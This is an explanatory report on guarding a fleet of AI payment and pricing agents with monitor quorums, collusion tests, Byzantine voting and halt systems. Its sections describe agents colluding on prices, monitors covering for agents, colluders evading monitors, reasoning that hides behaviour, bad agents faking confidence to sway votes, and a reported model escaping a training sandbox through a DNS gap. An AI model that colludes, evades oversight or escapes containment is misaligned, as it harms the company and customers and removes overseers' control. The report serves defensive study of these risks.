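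*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar count to the voters. It counts the fewest root causes that could reach enough voters to approve an action. Suppose the company requires three approvals out of five, and three of the monitors read the same vendor database. The count is one, because a single error in that database can reach three voters. Adding ten more monitors doesn't help as long as three approvals are enough, since the original three can still approve a payment by themselves. The company has to raise the threshold or move some monitors to another source. The paper also proves that discovering a shared cause can only lower the count, so a company that maps its dependencies carelessly will overrate its protection.

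They support this with proofs and simulations but no trials on live models, and the count concerns only unsafe approvals. A simple count of root causes also works poorly for the nine-monitor grid. To stop an attack on one family and one source, the gateway must refuse whenever two root causes could explain all the approvals. But when a good payment is attacked, two families could explain the four honest approvals that remain, so the gateway would refuse that payment too. The list of fail-prone sets avoids this problem because it includes "one family and one source" and leaves out "two families". However, the list depends on how well the company knows what its attackers can do, and a count is easier to maintain.

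### When there is no record to check

All these rules work best when a payment is either right or wrong and some record shows which. Some questions, such as whether a consultant's fee is reasonable, have no such record, and two honest monitors may disagree about them. A kernel of approvals is then no longer enough to decide, because it guarantees only that at least one honest monitor approved, and another honest monitor might have said no.

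If the gateway runs as several copies, one might receive enough approvals to pay while another receives enough rejections to refuse. To prevent this, each copy has to wait for a quorum, a group large enough that any two such groups share an honest monitor. If that monitor gives only one verdict per payment, the copies can't reach opposite decisions. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) restates the classical result that such quorums exist exactly when no three fail-prone sets together contain every monitor. If any t of the n monitors may fail, this condition becomes n > 3t. The corresponding condition for facts involves only two sets, so three sources are enough to check a fact when one may be forged, while a judgement needs four monitors when one may fail.

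Two companies that share monitors may disagree about which monitors could fail together. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) lets each participant keep its own list of possible joint failures, called a fail-prone system, and gives a condition under which the participants can still find workable quorums. The paper did not test companies sharing monitors, or monitors that make judgements.

Quorums ensure only that the company gets one answer, which may be a bad one. A misleading contract can fool all the monitors if they all read it. The ordinary errors that Kohli measured also matter more here, because there is no record to expose them. All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9% of those. Weighting the better judges more heavily barely helped. The standard methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers.

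The company can turn part of such a judgement into a factual check. It could have its buyers agree an hourly rate before the work starts and collect signed timesheets from the manager who supervised it. The monitors would then only need to check the fee against the agreed rate and the timesheets, and a person could decide whether the rate was reasonable.

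## Can collusion be detected from outputs?

Monitors that read the same forged record may approve the same fraud by mistake or because they agreed to. The gateway receives the same verdicts in both cases, so it cannot detect collusion from these verdicts alone.

Collusion means that agents or monitors work together toward a hidden aim that goes against the interests of the party they serve. It can be explicit, through messages or an agreement, or tacit, where each colluder watches what the others do and adapts. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, use a wider definition that covers any undesired cooperation. The wider definition is needed for pricing agents, because two agents that keep prices high may serve their owners well while harming customers.

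Three other things can look like collusion from outside:

| Explanation | Hard case | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Two pricing agents raise prices together without exchanging a message, and each would punish a price cut | Force one to cut its price and watch the other |
| Shared error | Two monitors approve a payment in yuan for an invoice in yen, because both currencies use the symbol ¥ | Spell out the currency and ask again |
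| Honest coordination | Two payment agents exchange private messages, then both hold back an invoice that one suspects is a duplicate | Check whether the invoice is a duplicate |
| Similar behaviour learned separately | Two sellers' agents have each learned to charge twice their cost, and each ignores the other | Force one to cut its price and watch the other |

Each test needs something beyond the agents' ordinary messages, such as a changed input, a forced action or an independent fact. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, concludes that no single firm's records are enough to determine whether agents collude.

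### Pricing agents that never exchange a message

Economists distinguish a cartel from ordinary high prices by asking whether anyone enforces the high prices. If one firm in a cartel undercuts the others, they respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. Tran and Yu (2026) test for this response in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copy a running simulated market, including the agents' histories and random seeds, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. They then compare its rival's behavior in the copy and the original.

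Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63 in the copy. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charge 1.81 in the original. In this game, even a firm that only maximises its current profit would lower its price by 29% to 44% of the cut, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response and check whether the cut loses money.

They trained small language models against different scripted rivals, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The main runs gave these results:

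| Rival during training | Price with its copy | Profit, compared with competition | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the agent's last price | Twice cost | 1.50 times | None | Yes |
| Often undercut the agent | Twice cost | 1.49 times | Matches it in full | No |

Prices and profits were almost identical across the agents, but only those trained against the undercutting rival enforced the high price. They did so by copying the other firm's last price, so even a positive test doesn't prove that an agent has a plan or a hidden aim. The enforcement was also fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

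A buyer usually can't copy its suppliers' agents. Tran and Yu suggest testing such agents in a replica of their market or comparing similar markets, though the results would be less certain. A test that cuts the price for only one period would also miss agents that punish only long or large deviations.

### Does it help to tell agents they are watched?

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments with two agents that set prices for competing firms. Both agents ran a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. In each of 300 periods, each agent received the history of prices, sales and profits and chose a new price. The researchers repeated each condition with 20 random seeds.

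Each unit cost 1 dollar to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone, was 1.47 dollars. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. The agents' histories began near the competitive price, and the main measure was how far profits rose above the competitive level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

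It is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Some agents also received a warning that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both:

| Instruction | No warning | Behaviour | Thoughts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.442 | 0.278 | 0.439 | 0.278 |
| Same, with a hint that cooperation pays | 0.323 | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.318 |
| Same, with an order to collude | 0.611 | 0.599 | 0.525 | 0.593 |

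The fall from 0.442 to 0.278 may be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap widely. The rise from 0.323 to 0.621 is less likely to be due to chance, since those intervals don't overlap. But the rise disappeared when the warning mentioned both behaviour and thoughts, so its cause is unclear.

When agents running the small model were told to avoid collusion, the average price rose to 1.90 dollars, close to the monopoly price. Their profit gain was only 0.188 because they priced badly, so an observer who tracked only profits would have counted this as an improvement for customers. GPT-5.4 did follow the instruction. Its profit gain fell from 0.202 to zero, and its price fell to the competitive level. The small model's response is therefore weak evidence of how more capable models respond to instructions.

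Fines from another AI agent had little effect with two firms, and with three firms the profit gain rose from 0.154 to 0.308. That agent was told to fine as little as possible, so this was a weak test of penalties. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a stronger penalty on DeepSeek-V3.1. Garra's index measures prices instead of profits, again with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. Under the prompt that produced high prices, a warning about monitoring lowered the index from 0.569 to 0.242. A penalty that grew with persistent overpricing lowered it to 0.080, although the agents received no explanation of the penalty and their notes did not clearly show that they had recognised it. These results are exploratory because each condition had only seven runs.

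Reading the agents' reasoning may not show whether they are colluding either. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers altered internal activations and raised the profit gain from 0.013 to 0.781. A model that judged the reasoning text put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of seven judges tracked the change. Because the alteration was artificial, this shows that reasoning text can fail to reflect behaviour, but not how often that happens. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), GPT-5's reasoning matched its pricing behaviour most closely in a three-firm market, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. Even if an agent accurately explains that it matched a rival's price because that was profitable, the explanation doesn't establish whether it was colluding.

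### Three ways to overrate a collusion detector

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, studied probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to detect collusion. An outside observer cannot see activations, but the mistakes that inflated the probes' scores can affect other monitors too.

In the main test, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to push the option the evidence didn't support. Other runs only resembled collusion, such as those where agents coordinated honestly in private or received the secret instructions but refused to follow them.

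Scoring a monitor after the outcome can overstate how well it detects collusion. A rule that flagged votes for the wrong option reached an AUROC of 0.990, where 0.5 is chance, but it detected nothing before the vote. Two outside language models that read only the public conversation scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. The payment company should therefore test its monitors on requests before any money moves, and include failed frauds in the tests.

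**A detector may pick up the instruction to collude instead of the decision to collude.** The published probe could not tell agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). A better-trained probe scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instructions from the model's input text. An outside observer can't read the instructions, but it can still pick up their side effects. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, message count and group size scored 0.883 at separating colluders from ordinary agents, but 0.542 at separating them from refusers. A fair test for the payment company would include agents that read a bribe offer in an invoice and ignored it.

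**Testers can forget how little the public record contains.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote. A probe that beats a text monitor on these attempts may do so only because it has access to evidence that the text monitor lacks. For an outside observer, this lack of public evidence is more an example of the total variation limit on detection than a pitfall in testing.

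Mohsin and Rahman tried to measure that limit with a classifier given every agent's public position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of collusion attempts. They call this an upper bound, but two of their own text monitors caught 20% and 25%, so the wording must contain clues that the positions don't. Most of the silent attempts also failed, and only 19% of successful attempts were silent.

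All the colluders in these main tests had been told to collude, and agents that collude without being told to may behave differently. On a separate set of conversations where agents colluded openly, a simple word-based classifier scored 0.89, while the probe performed at chance. Reading outputs can work well when colluders discuss their plan where the monitor can read it.

### Which human remedies work on agents?

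Idowu and colleagues sort society's defences against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI. Their survey is conceptual and doesn't test the proposals. Many of these defences assume that a wrongdoer keeps the same identity, fears punishment and remembers what happened, none of which is certain for an AI agent:

| Measure | Version for AI agents | Stable identity? | Fear of penalty? | Memory? |
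|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, remove tools or exclude the agent | Yes, for lasting penalties | Only to deter in advance | To learn from a penalty |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Spare the first colluder that reports the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring and auditing | Keep logs, search for anomalies, audit at random | To link an agent's actions | Only to deter | In the logs, not the agent |
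| Market design | Use sealed bids, add sellers, share less information | No | No | No |
| Governance | Separate overseers from operators, deploy in stages, allow shutdown | For the people responsible | For the people responsible | In the company's records |

A sanction attached to a model's name is easy to escape. A vendor could change "Model A" by 1%, rename it "Model A.1" and start with a clean reputation. The payment company can avoid this by writing the penalty into the vendor's contract, because the vendor keeps its legal identity and cares about losing money. Taking away an agent's tools works even if the agent has no fear of sanctions. Garra's hidden penalty apparently didn't depend on fear either, but it did depend on memory, since the agents received past prices and profits and could adjust to them.

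Leniency for colluders who confess is the most demanding method. It works on companies because they know what they did and what they stand to lose. MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing its cartel with other truck manufacturers in Europe. An agent may not remember its earlier actions, or may not represent them internally as collusion. It might also file false reports, and a group of agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Separate whistleblower agents avoid some of these problems, but someone still has to verify their reports.

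Monitoring can work without the agents' cooperation, but the company must know which agent took each action. Random audits make it harder for agents to save their good behavior for times when they expect scrutiny. Warning agents about the monitor can make collusion harder to detect. When Mohsin and Rahman told all their agents about the monitor, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general shift in scores, and resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of it.

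Market design seems the most promising approach for agents because it changes what they can gain. In Garra's experiment, adding a third seller that priced randomly around the old competitive level brought the index to −0.367, measured against a new benchmark for the larger market. Part of the effect was ordinary competition. More sellers don't always help, though. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, adding a third agent lowered the average profit gain from 0.442 to 0.154 under the plain instruction, but with a hint to cooperate, the gain rose from 0.323 to 0.418, with wide error margins.

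Restricting information can also obstruct honest work. If payment agents can't exchange messages, they can't warn each other about a duplicate invoice. Hiding identities would weaken the company's monitoring unless its logs recorded the real identities.

Governance mostly works through people. For example, the team that benefits from fast payments shouldn't be able to change the fraud alarm's threshold. This doesn't settle whether the model's developer, the vendor or the company is responsible when agents collude without instructions.

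### Who is colluding with whom?

Two payment agents could collude by having agent 7 record a delivery that never arrived and agent 12 pay for it. Each action looks normal, and the payment satisfies the approval rule if approval relies on agent 7's record. The company can catch the false record by comparing it with the warehouse's own count, whether the agents colluded or agent 7 made a mistake.

Monitors could also collude with each other. In Mohsin and Rahman's second task, some members of a code-review board had instructions to approve a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. In 316 of 504 attempts, every colluding reviewer voted to approve the change. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier given all the public positions caught 36% of attempts before the vote. Adding reviewers helps only if enough of them are outside the colluding group.

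A monitor could instead shield an agent by not reporting its violations. This is especially hard to detect from outputs because the monitor reports nothing whether it hid a violation or missed it. If the monitor works alone, the agent needs only one accomplice. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may corrupt the AI systems that oversee them, but do not test how often this happens.

The company could plant a harmless fake violation in the agent's name and check whether the monitor reports it. If the monitor doesn't, that would justify an investigation, though it wouldn't prove collusion. Reporting the violation would be weak evidence of honesty, since a colluding monitor might recognise the test. A second monitor that receives the same events and has no contact with the agent gives better protection.

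### Planning for collusion without detecting it

The company can avoid having to detect collusion by assuming that any group that could collude will fail together. The counts based on t already allow for this, because Byzantine monitors may coordinate. A company that sets t = 3 is protected against three colluding monitors without identifying them or proving that they coordinated.

If collusion seems most likely among monitors from the same developer, each developer's monitors form one entry in the fail-prone system, the list of groups that may fail together. Suppose the company checks facts such as account numbers with four monitors from developer A, two from B and one from C. If the gateway requires approvals from at least two developers, A's monitors alone can't block a good payment or approve a fraudulent one, even if A also built the agent making the payment.

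With this protection, seven monitors provide only three independent assessments. It also fails if monitors from two developers collude. To guard against that, the company would need a longer list and probably more developers.

Similarly, a buyer that checks a supplier's quote against a rival's should count the two quotes as one piece of evidence if the two pricing agents might be colluding. The buyer then needs another reference, such as the supplier's production costs or a quote from a new seller.

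The design costs much more when all the monitors share a developer. The list then puts every monitor in one group, so even unanimous approval could come from colluders, however many monitors the company buys. To approve a payment safely, the company needs a check from outside the group, such as a person or an ordinary program that compares the payment with a trusted record.

If the fleet makes 1,000 payments a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which is more than four full-time clerks can do. The company could reduce this work by letting the monitors approve payments under 500 euros and sending larger ones to a person. Colluding monitors could still approve many small frauds, so the gateway would also need a daily limit on the total paid without human review. A limit of 5,000 euros would cap the company's daily loss from these payments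 at that amount, even if every monitor colluded.

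## Can a group of AI agents keep bad members in check by voting?

Some researchers propose that agents check one another instead of relying on separate monitors, which might collude. For example, before a company sends a payment, several agents would each decide whether it should go ahead, share their answers and vote, using a protocol that still works if a limited number of them are bad.

The usual model for such a vote is Byzantine agreement, which in the standard setting needs at least 3t+1 members to tolerate t bad ones. It guarantees that all honest members eventually decide the same thing. Most versions also guarantee that if every honest member starts with the same proposal, the group adopts it. Under that rule, if a forged invoice fools every honest agent into proposing payment, the group will pay it.

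### Agreement on a wrong answer

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves that a group can agree on a harmful action even when every member is honest. All members receive the same request and follow the protocol, but enough of them misjudge the request to approve it. The paper also proves that no rule can prevent this by counting votes alone. Whatever set of votes would get a good payment approved, members who misjudge a bad payment may cast exactly the same votes, and the rule must then approve that payment too.

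A safe rule needs something besides the votes, such as a trusted checker, independent evidence or a limit on how many honest members can be wrong together. Suppose the company can estimate that limit. Let e be the largest number of honest agents that would wrongly approve the same bad payment, and u the largest number that would fail to approve a good one. If a payment needs q approvals from n agents, three conditions apply:

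- q must be more than t + e, or the bad and mistaken agents could approve a bad payment by themselves.
- q must be at most n − t − u, or the bad agents could block a good payment by refusing to vote.
- 2q must be more than n + t, so that any two groups of q share an honest agent and the group can't reach two opposite decisions.

With ten agents, t = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, a threshold of six or seven approvals meets all three conditions. But if all ten run on the same model and a single invoice can fool the nine honest ones, e is 9. The first condition then requires eleven approvals, which ten agents can't provide. Giving the agents different instructions may not help much. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that agents with different prompts or roles can still share the weaknesses of their model.

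### Agents that can't settle on a number

The classical theorems also assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly, which language models may not do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a simple game. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another.

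Even with no bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so today's much stronger models would probably do better. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4. A warning that bad agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four bad agents to a group of eight honest ones, the group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. For a payment company with a fail-closed gateway, that kind of failure would leave invoices unpaid rather than allow money to be stolen.

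Without bad agents, an ordinary program could win in one round by choosing the lowest number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) similarly found that prompted agents failed to agree in settings where a classical algorithm would succeed, and that wrapping the agents in classical filters helped.

Agents may also abandon an agreement. In an example from *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. A classical protocol would make the majority answer, 17, final, but language models often change their answers after reading each other's reasoning. It therefore seems sensible to have an ordinary program collect the votes, close the ballot and announce the result, and to use the AI agents only for their judgements.

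### Votes weighted by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most striking claim for voting. It reports that its method, CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident agents, succeeded with six of seven agents (85.7%) faulty. Classical agreement tolerates at most two faulty agents in a group of seven.

CP-WBFT measures confidence in one of two ways. The prompt version has each agent rate its own confidence from 0 to 1. The hidden version applies a small classifier, trained on right and wrong answers, to the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is correct. Each agent then adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. Finally, the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

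Zheng and colleagues tested the method on ten school mathematics problems and ten questions about safety. When every agent could communicate with every other, the results were:

| Version | Task | Agents right before voting | Group right after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Mathematics | 14.3% | 100% |
| Hidden | Safety | 14.3% | 100% |
| Prompt | Mathematics | 70.0% | 90% |
| Prompt | Safety | 25.7% | 30% |

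The version with perfect scores requires access to activations, which a company that buys black-box agents doesn't have. The prompt version can be used on black-box agents, but with it the group was right on the safety questions only 20% to 40% of the time, depending on how the agents were connected.

These results are consistent with the one-third limit, which applies to members that may do anything. The six "faulty" agents were weaker models that tried to answer correctly and followed the protocol. In the prompt version's mathematics test, an average of 4.9 of the seven agents were right before voting. The honest agent accounts for at most one of these, so on average at least 3.9 of the six faulty agents were right. The researchers had also picked questions that stronger models tend to get right and weaker ones wrong, which makes it easier to find the right answer using a measure of confidence.

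The tasks also matter, because each question had a definite answer. When members can check an answer, one correct member may be enough, however many others are wrong. Six agents might claim that 391 is a prime number, but if the seventh answers "17 × 23", anyone can multiply the two and confirm it. The hidden version has a similar advantage, because its classifier in effect monitors the agents' internals.

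### Bad agents can lie about their confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues object in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) that a bad agent can report any confidence. Suppose six honest agents reject a payment with confidence 0.9, and one bad agent approves it with confidence 1.0. Under CP-WBFT's rule, all six honest agents switch to the bad agent's answer, and the group approves the payment unanimously. Adding honest agents doesn't help unless one of them also has confidence 1.0.

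Weighting votes by confidence may help little even when every agent is honest. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven such methods with plain majority voting across eight models and five benchmarks. None gave a statistically significant improvement.

In Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent ignores what others say about their confidence and scores their answers itself. In each round, an agent:

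1. receives its neighbours' answers,
2. scores them and its own answer for correctness,
3. discards up to t of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own,
4. writes a new answer using the ones that remain.

Here t is the largest number of bad neighbours any agent may have. The method also places a condition on the communication graph, the map of which agents exchange messages. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with t+1 or more neighbours outside its group. With t = 1, this rules out a graph where eight agents form two groups of four and each agent has only one neighbour in the other group. Every agent in that graph might discard its only answer from the other group, and the two groups could settle on different decisions.

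Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven, with bad agents that gave a weaker model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows how often the majority was right after six rounds, across the graphs they tested:

| Task | Strong, weak and bad agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 4, 2, 1 | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 4, 2, 1 | 17–27% | 73–83% |
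| AIME 2025 competition | 4, 2, 1 | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025 competition | 4, 0, 3 | 10% | 93% |

The comparison is biased towards SAC, because the attack used false confidence scores, which affect CP-WBFT but which SAC never uses. Discussion can also do harm, as the last row shows. The four strong agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and solved every HMMT problem before exchanging any messages. A simple count of first answers would have given a correct majority of four to three every time, but after six rounds with SAC the majority was right only 93% of the time.

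SAC guarantees that if an agent has at most t bad neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct, because a wrong answer that sounds convincing can also score that high. An overconfident agent may also discard correct answers because it scores its own mistake higher. When *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persuasive bad member, the honest agents' accuracy fell from about 68% to 37% with SAC and 32% with CP-WBFT.

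A well-designed graph can't correct a mistake that the honest agents share. In tests on small models, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that the connections between agents poorly predicted where the group ended up, and that some models came to agree confidently on false claims.

### Separate agents as judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question without communicating, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system selects the answer with the best combined score.

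DecentLLMs has no leader. In a leader-based system, the group votes on the leader's answer, so a bad leader can waste a round and a mediocre leader's answer can win even when a better one exists. In Jo and Park's simulations, DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were bad, while the leader-based systems took longer with each bad leader. On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules. However, Jo and Park didn't run the leader-based votes. They assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way or halfway down the list, so the size of the gap depends on that assumption.

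DecentLLMs combines evaluators' scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, to limit the influence of dishonest evaluators. A single extreme score can shift an average a lot but has only a limited effect on the geometric median.

Jo and Park tested this on one question with eight honest evaluators and up to seven bad ones. The bad evaluators gave full marks to a bad worker and zero to everyone else. The system chose the right answer with up to six bad evaluators, but with seven it chose the bad worker's answer, even though most evaluators were still honest. This is probably because each evaluator pulls the geometric median towards its own scores with equal force. Seven bad evaluators with identical scores all pull in the same direction, so their combined force can be stronger than that of eight honest evaluators whose scores differ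 slightly and pull in different directions.

The bad worker was also easy to recognise, because it inserted advertisements and changed numbers. Honest answers were harder to judge. With one bad evaluator, the winning answer scored 88.2, but a wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of two correct ones. Some of the evaluators were much stronger models than the workers, and their only job was to judge other agents' work. They were effectively monitors, so the design still needs monitors even though it has no leader.

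### Seven correct answers and no quorum

In classical agreement, votes count together only if they are identical down to the last character. Language models rarely word an answer the same way twice. Suppose seven agents have to decide what to do with invoice 17, which duplicates invoice 12. With t = 2, a decision needs 2t+1 = 5 matching answers:

| Agent | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hold invoice 17. It duplicates invoice 12. |
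| 2 | Don't pay 17, it's a repeat of 12. |
| 3 | Invoice 12 already covers this delivery, so hold 17. |
| 4 | HOLD 17 (duplicate of 12) |
| 5 | 17 is a copy of 12 and should not be paid. |
| 6 | Do not release payment for invoice 17; see invoice 12. |
| 7 | Hold 17 until the supplier explains why it matches 12. |

All seven are right, but an exact comparison finds seven different answers with one vote each, so there is no quorum.

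The company could ask an AI judge to group the answers by meaning. A good judge would put all seven together. A strict one might separate answer 3, which never mentions a duplicate, answer 6, which gives no clear reason, and answer 7, which allows payment later. That would leave four votes when five are needed. A lenient judge might also accept "Hold invoice 12. It duplicates invoice 17", which has almost the same words as answer 1 but blocks the wrong invoice. If a bad agent submits that sentence and the system acts on its wording, five honest votes could count toward the wrong action. If each agent did its own grouping instead, two honest agents could disagree about whether there is a quorum.

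In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) measured how hard this kind of grouping is. They had bad agents give the same verdict as the honest ones but for corrupted reasons, then used a filter that compared the agents' reasoning with an embedding model. When set to reject 5% of honest answers, the filter caught at most 8% of the attacks. Honest answers differed from one another more than the attacks differed from them. A simpler comparison of the words used caught 38% to 80%. When the researchers required a stricter output format, the differences between honest answers shrank about twentyfold, while the attacks differed from honest answers as much as before.

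The payment agents could likewise fill in a form with fields for an action, an invoice number and a reason from a fixed list. All seven would then submit "hold, 17, duplicate", and exact matching would work. Agent 7's condition about the supplier would be lost unless the form had a field for it.

A strict format doesn't protect the count. Xu and colleagues found a flaw in their protocol when ten agents, two of them bad, judged whether some evidence supported a claim. The honest agents voted five to three that the evidence was insufficient. Both bad agents voted "supported", which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule favoured "supported". The protocol certified the wrong verdict with five valid signatures. The researchers now require a lead of at least one vote, which prevents this attack. If there are t bad agents, the lead must be more than t votes to guarantee that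 the certified verdict is the honest agents' most common one, because the bad agents can add up to t votes to the wrong side.

### When can voting replace a monitor?

Voting works best against accidental errors on questions with definite answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several different models choose among twelve answers to each problem. Their consensus beat every other practical selection method tested, and in one competition it picked a correct answer whenever the twelve included one. None of these models was under attack. A vote in a fixed format could reasonably replace a separate AI monitor if a company mainly worries about occasional mistakes, its agents fail for different reasons, and wrong answers are easy to correct.

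Voting is a poor replacement for monitoring when one cause can affect most of the voters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) studies groups in which the majority has been instructed to favour the same wrong answer, and no vote on final answers can correct that. A fleet of payment agents that all run on one model could easily become such a group. Having the agents take turns writing a single chain of reasoning raised accuracy considerably, because the minority could correct errors along the way, but the tests used problems with verifiable answers.

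A vote also can't stop an agent that is able to act without approval. An agent that holds the bank credentials can still send the money after losing the vote thirty-nine to one. The company therefore needs the gateway even if the agents vote, and the gateway can check both payment rules exactly, without relying on any agent's judgment. Voting would also take many model calls. With SAC, seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls for each decision, and forty agents would take 520.

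For the payment company, voting is most useful for checks the gateway can't make, such as whether two differently worded invoices cover the same delivery. The safest arrangement is to let the agents vote to hold a payment the gateway would allow, but never to release one it would block. A corrupted majority could then delay legitimate payments or fail to stop a duplicate, but it couldn't get an unapproved payment through or break the daily limit.

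## How can a misbehaving agent be contained before its behaviour spreads?

A gateway can block a bad payment, but the agent that requested it can try again or pass the idea on to other agents. Containment means limiting what a misbehaving agent can affect, by blocking, isolating or halting it. The payment company has six main responses:

| Response | Speed | Can the company reverse it? | Harm if the alarm was false |
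|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Immediate, if the gateway is holding it | Yes | One invoice is late |
| Withdraw permissions | Seconds, or longer if the agent has a pass that hasn't expired | Yes | The agent's invoices wait |
| Isolate the agent | Seconds to minutes | Mostly, but unfinished work may be lost | Its invoices wait and other agents get no replies from it |
| Cut links between agents | Seconds, on channels the company controls | Yes | Agents can't warn or help each other |
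| Halt the fleet | Under a minute, with the right system in place | Yes, but restarting may take weeks | No supplier gets paid |
| Undo the effects | Hours to weeks | Often not | The company takes back a genuine payment |

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. If only 1% of alarms are true, holding a suspicious 3,000-euro payment for review prevents an expected loss of 30 euros, which justifies a delay that costs 10 euros. Halting the fleet, if it costs 20,000 euros and would prevent a loss of 100,000, is justified only when the alarm has at least a one-in-five chance of being true.

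Undoing the effects of misbehaviour is the least dependable response. The bank may recover a payment, but other agents may already have copied a false approval into their notes. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rollback becomes much harder once agents share memory.

Restarting can also be slow. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed paused jobs one by one, and some stayed paused until it could move them to safer environments.

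### What happens when the halt system fails?

Halts can fail open or closed, just as gateways can. A halt that relies on sending each agent a stop message fails open, because an agent that never receives the message keeps running. To make the halt fail closed, the company could require a permit that expires every 30 seconds and have the gateway reject any agent without one. However, a crash of the permit server, or an attack on it, would then stop the whole fleet.

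Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause harm. If the agent has taken money out of one account but hasn't yet paid it into another, a halt leaves the transfer half finished. The gateway should therefore complete or cancel any unfinished transfer.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an OpenAI rule that halts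 a process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the rule applied to this run, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a central system called Control Room can stop the output of models used in research within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. The delay arises because the servers briefly store the result of each permission check, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, frontier models used in research stop producing output.

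OpenAI has also removed live internet access from frontier training. It uses sandboxes, virtual machines and a network boundary around the whole computing cluster, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between supposedly isolated tasks.

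A payment company could copy the halt system but not the offline environment, because its agents have to reach the bank. OpenAI has the same problem with models its staff use for everyday work. Those models can reach the internet, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on training them to behave well.

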